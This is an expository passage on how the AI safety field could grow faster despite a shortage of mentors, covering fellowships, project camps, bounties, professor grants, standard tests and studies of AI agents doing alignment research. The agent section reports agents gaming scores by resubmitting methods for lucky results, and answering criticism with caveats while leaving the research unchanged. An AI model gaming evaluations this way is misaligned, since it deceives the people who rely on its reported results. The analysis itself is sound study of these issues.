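If fellowships have to admit many people to find a few excellent ones, someone has to supervise them all. People in AI safety have tried or proposed several ways to supervise fellows with less of mentors' time, and some ways to get research done without training anyone. Most of these approaches change one or more inputs of the growth equation.

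### Research managers and short trials

MATS employs research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and give them feedback between meetings so that mentors can concentrate on the research. This should raise s, the number of trainees per mentor. Suppose a mentor gives each fellow two hours a week and a research manager handles 45 minutes of that instead. The mentor could then supervise 6.4 fellows in the time that four used to take, and the doubling time in the earlier fellowship example would fall from 20 months to about 15.

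The number of fellows per mentor at MATS has fallen since 2023, so research managers don't seem to have helped each mentor take on more fellows. They may instead have helped recruit mentors. If a mentor can do a useful job in fewer hours, more busy researchers will agree to mentor, which raises q, the share of trainees who become mentors.

A research manager can see that a project is late but may not see that it was a bad idea, and someone who could see both would often be qualified to mentor. Good managers are also in demand elsewhere. In its interviews, MATS found growing demand for "Amplifiers", its term for people who facilitate research and run projects across organisations. But an Amplifier doesn't need years of experience in safety research, so the field can probably hire one from outside more easily than it can find a mentor.

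Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted to save time with four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates. The trials would test who can work well in a particular organisation but train hardly anyone, so they wouldn't speed up growth as much as shorter training does in the growth equation. Candidates would also produce less research.

### Project leads at AI Safety Camp

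AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that began in 2018, tries to run without established mentors. Anyone can apply to lead a project. The organisers help applicants write a plan, recruit a team for those they accept, and expect the leads to do part of the work. This lets people lead others sooner, which shortens D, the time between finishing training and mentoring. If D fell to zero in the fellowship example and nothing else changed, the field would double in about 11 months.

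Critics worry about inexperienced people leading other inexperienced people. The organisers reply that leading one well-planned project is much easier than general mentoring. They accept projects that have a reasonable plan and some explanation of how the work could reduce risks from AI, and they let participants judge whether a project is worth their time.

Most of the evidence comes from former participants. One, who later joined the safety organisation Apollo, thought that four of the six people on its interpretability team had attended a camp. Another guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, but had found MATS more useful. These accounts show that some good researchers attended the camp, but they might have entered the field anyway.

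The Apollo researcher's own camp also had projects proposed by established mentors, so that experience is weak evidence of how well the camp works without them. A better test would compare what participants are doing a few years after working under experienced or inexperienced leads at the camp.

### Paying for answers

Boyd Kane has proposed paying people for research results instead of giving them fellowship places. According to *Industrializing a small field* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, he thinks fellowships reject over 95 per cent of qualified applicants because the number of mentors doesn't grow with demand. That figure is closer to the share of all applicants they reject, and it is uncertain how many of those are qualified.

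Under Kane's scheme, researchers would post open questions on a website, funders would attach a bounty to each, and anyone could try to answer. Newcomers could also learn from a bounty that someone experienced thinks the question is worth months of work, which they would otherwise need to hear from a mentor. The scheme resembles a large increase in s in the growth equation, because any number of people can work on a posted question.

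A researcher who mentors for MATS objected in the comments that bounties would not relieve the shortage of mentors because checking answers takes too much time. Questions that are both important and precise enough to judge are also hard to write. The mentor expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour spent on bounties.

A rough example supports the objection. Judging 20 answers to a bounty question takes 100 hours if each answer takes five. Mentoring a fellow for two hours a week over 12 weeks takes 24 hours, and the fellow gets guidance throughout. If only one answer wins the bounty, the other 19 people may get neither money nor much feedback.

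Kane had anticipated the problem and suggested using a prediction market. The funder would bet that no paper answering the question would reach a certain number of citations. A researcher with a good answer would bet the opposite just before publishing, and collect the money if the paper reached that number. This would save experts' time, but the researcher might wait a year to be paid, and well-connected people get cited more easily. Another commenter pointed out that few people can afford to work unpaid for nine months when they might win nothing.

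Bounties are common in open-source software and computer security, where people can often test whether a fix works or a flaw exists. They could work in AI safety for similar tasks, such as reproducing a published result, but they may not be a reliable way to attract newcomers. An earlier prize for alignment research drew about 30 fewer entries in a later round than in its first, and one entrant guessed that the polish of the winning entries had put people off.

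### Recruiting professors and their groups

*Industrializing a small field* argues that funders should recruit senior academics instead of waiting for applications. Its model is Vannevar Bush, who organised American science during the Second World War by recruiting a few senior figures, who then brought in other physicists. The post proposes that funders offer whole computer science groups enough money to switch to AI safety.

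The post's main example is AI verification, which looks for ways to check that AI developers are keeping to an agreement. Researchers in this area have adopted a framework by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for dealing with people who will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. The post found no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked either of them to do more of this work, though funders may have asked privately.

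Recruiting professors increases lateral entry (m in the growth equation). The largest recent attempt is the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to Irving's *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), one of its core aims was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory to work on safety, including people new to the field.

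According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in its first round, shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Its total funding had reached £27 million, or £450,000 per project if all of it went to those 60. £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, and the projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

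Many of the grantees are senior people from other fields:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method, based on ideas from physics, that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn.
- Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.
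- The cryptographers Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Or Zamir and Venkatesan Guruswami also received grants.

If half of the 60 projects each brought in one senior researcher who stayed, the field would gain 30 mentors. Assuming a quarter of its staff are mentors, the field needs about 85 new ones a year at its present growth rate, so 30 would be more than a third of a year's need. If each also supervised two doctoral students, as the average American engineering professor does, the field would gain 60 trainees without using any fellowship places. On these assumptions, the fund would have spent £900,000 per new mentor. This is expensive, but the money also pays for research, and AI safety currently has more money than its grantmakers can spend.

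The grants may change some professors' research less than this calculation assumes. *Industrializing a small field* notes that the cryptographers' projects are mostly about watermarks, hidden backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard, with only one explicitly about verification. These topics are close to ordinary cryptography, and a professor can go back to other work when the grant ends.

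New entrants also take up some of the existing experts' time. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped all 101 shortlisted applicants to its fund, *The Alignment Project*, improve their proposals. According to the fund's website, AISI can also provide each project with a researcher "to bounce ideas off". But talking regularly to a professor should take much less time than supervising a beginner, and the professor can pass on what they learn to a whole group.

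One early sign of this is a course that Vaikuntanathan taught at MIT in 2026 with Shafi Goldwasser, another leading cryptographer. Their slides for *Introduction to the Cryptographic Lens on Machine Learning* (2026) list robustness and alignment as one of six modules. They might have taught the course without the grant, but its students learned about alignment from people outside the field's usual training programmes.

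The larger problem is that lateral entry speeds up growth only while it continues. AISI originally said a second round would open in summer 2026. It now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

### Standard tests

AI safety can also give newcomers ready-made ways to check their work, as deep learning did with benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, and MASK tests whether it lies under pressure. Petri, a free auditing tool, puts a model through simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Free software such as AISI's Inspect lets researchers run many tests without writing new code for each. These tools reduce the training newcomers need to get results and the mentor time needed to interpret them, so T should fall and s should rise.

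This works only for questions that a test can settle. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not, and safety research includes both.

| Work | What others can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model resist harmful requests | How often it complies on a standard test | Whether the test covers the attacks people will use |
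| Proving a theorem about a training method | Whether the proof is correct | Whether its assumptions fit real systems |
| Searching a model for dangerous behaviour | Whether a reported example is real | Which behaviours to look for, and what it means to find none |
| Deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy | Whether each experiment was run as described | How much the experiments together say about the model |

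Researchers can't check the last of these by releasing a possibly dangerous system and watching what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or artificial situations, and then judge how far the results apply. Bowkis and colleagues especially worry about combining evidence. Ten reassuring experiments provide much less assurance than they seem to if all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

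Standard tests still help researchers find out which methods fail, and better tests can make more of the work checkable. But experienced people have to write them, and the tests go out of date as models improve.

### AI agents as researchers

Where a test exists, AI agents may be able to do much of the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and started again.

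The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes on each test:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to 1. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests for each behaviour with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

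The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they usually reduced the behaviour in Petri audits.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven behaviours, and two of them contributed a second idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

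Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents could learn from each result and share it. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The comparison would be fairer if the researchers could revise their ideas, or if the agents also had only one attempt.

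Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This suggests that experienced people's research taste added little at that stage. But they had already done much of a mentor's work by choosing the behaviours, finding tests that measured them and writing the rules.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed most of this help. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, they gave an agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 to spend on using the model. Researchers from the original teams reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

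The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and began with hypotheses similar to those of the original researchers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the AI reviewers caught many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research, and treated serious faults much like minor ones. A mentor would normally tell a student which criticisms matter.

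Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

Both studies used the same model, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference in outcomes. Agents with a score to improve could try many methods and keep whatever worked, while agents given an open question had to decide what would count as a good answer.

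Automated research lets each experienced researcher get more research done, as technicians and machines did at the genome centres. It doesn't directly change any of the inputs in the growth equation, which counts people who can mentor. The savings could be large, since Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour and estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computers that train the models.

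How much of mentors' time AI saves depends on how much checking its results need. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. Some will be errors no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

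Chen and colleagues tried to make checking easier. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, and another AI compared the paper with the code. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. But reading all 1,601 papers at an hour each would take one person about 40 working weeks. People can save time by reading only the best few, but they need a reliable score for the task to tell which those are.

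### What happens to junior researchers

Automation could ease the shortage of mentors now and make it worse later. Much of what junior researchers are hired to do is engineering that AI agents can already do, and many juniors learn by doing it. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They still mostly wanted "Iterators", who run experiments quickly on an existing research programme, but most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

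If juniors can't get a first job, fewer will become mentors. Halving q in the fellowship example lengthens the doubling time from 20 months to 32.

Interviewees also told MATS that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Seniors notice badly designed code and correct it, whereas juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. These are impressions, and the study of a software company described earlier found no clear difference between senior and less senior engineers in how much AI raised their output. Both could be true, because that study mainly counted code changes, and a badly designed change counts as much as a good one.

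AI tools might also help juniors learn. A newcomer who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take gets more practice at choosing them, which may be why phage researchers learned so quickly. One self-taught student in the discussion of Kane's proposal said AI systems had provided some of what a mentor normally would, such as quick feedback and literature summaries. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at deciding which problems and criticisms matter, so a junior who relies on similar tools may not learn that skill from them.

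Fellowships could spend less time on engineering and more on choosing problems. MATS suggests that training people to set research agendas may be worth more than training more people to work on existing ones. Such training would probably take more of a mentor's time per fellow. A programme that halves the number of fellows per mentor has to double the share of fellows who become mentors to keep the field growing at the same rate.
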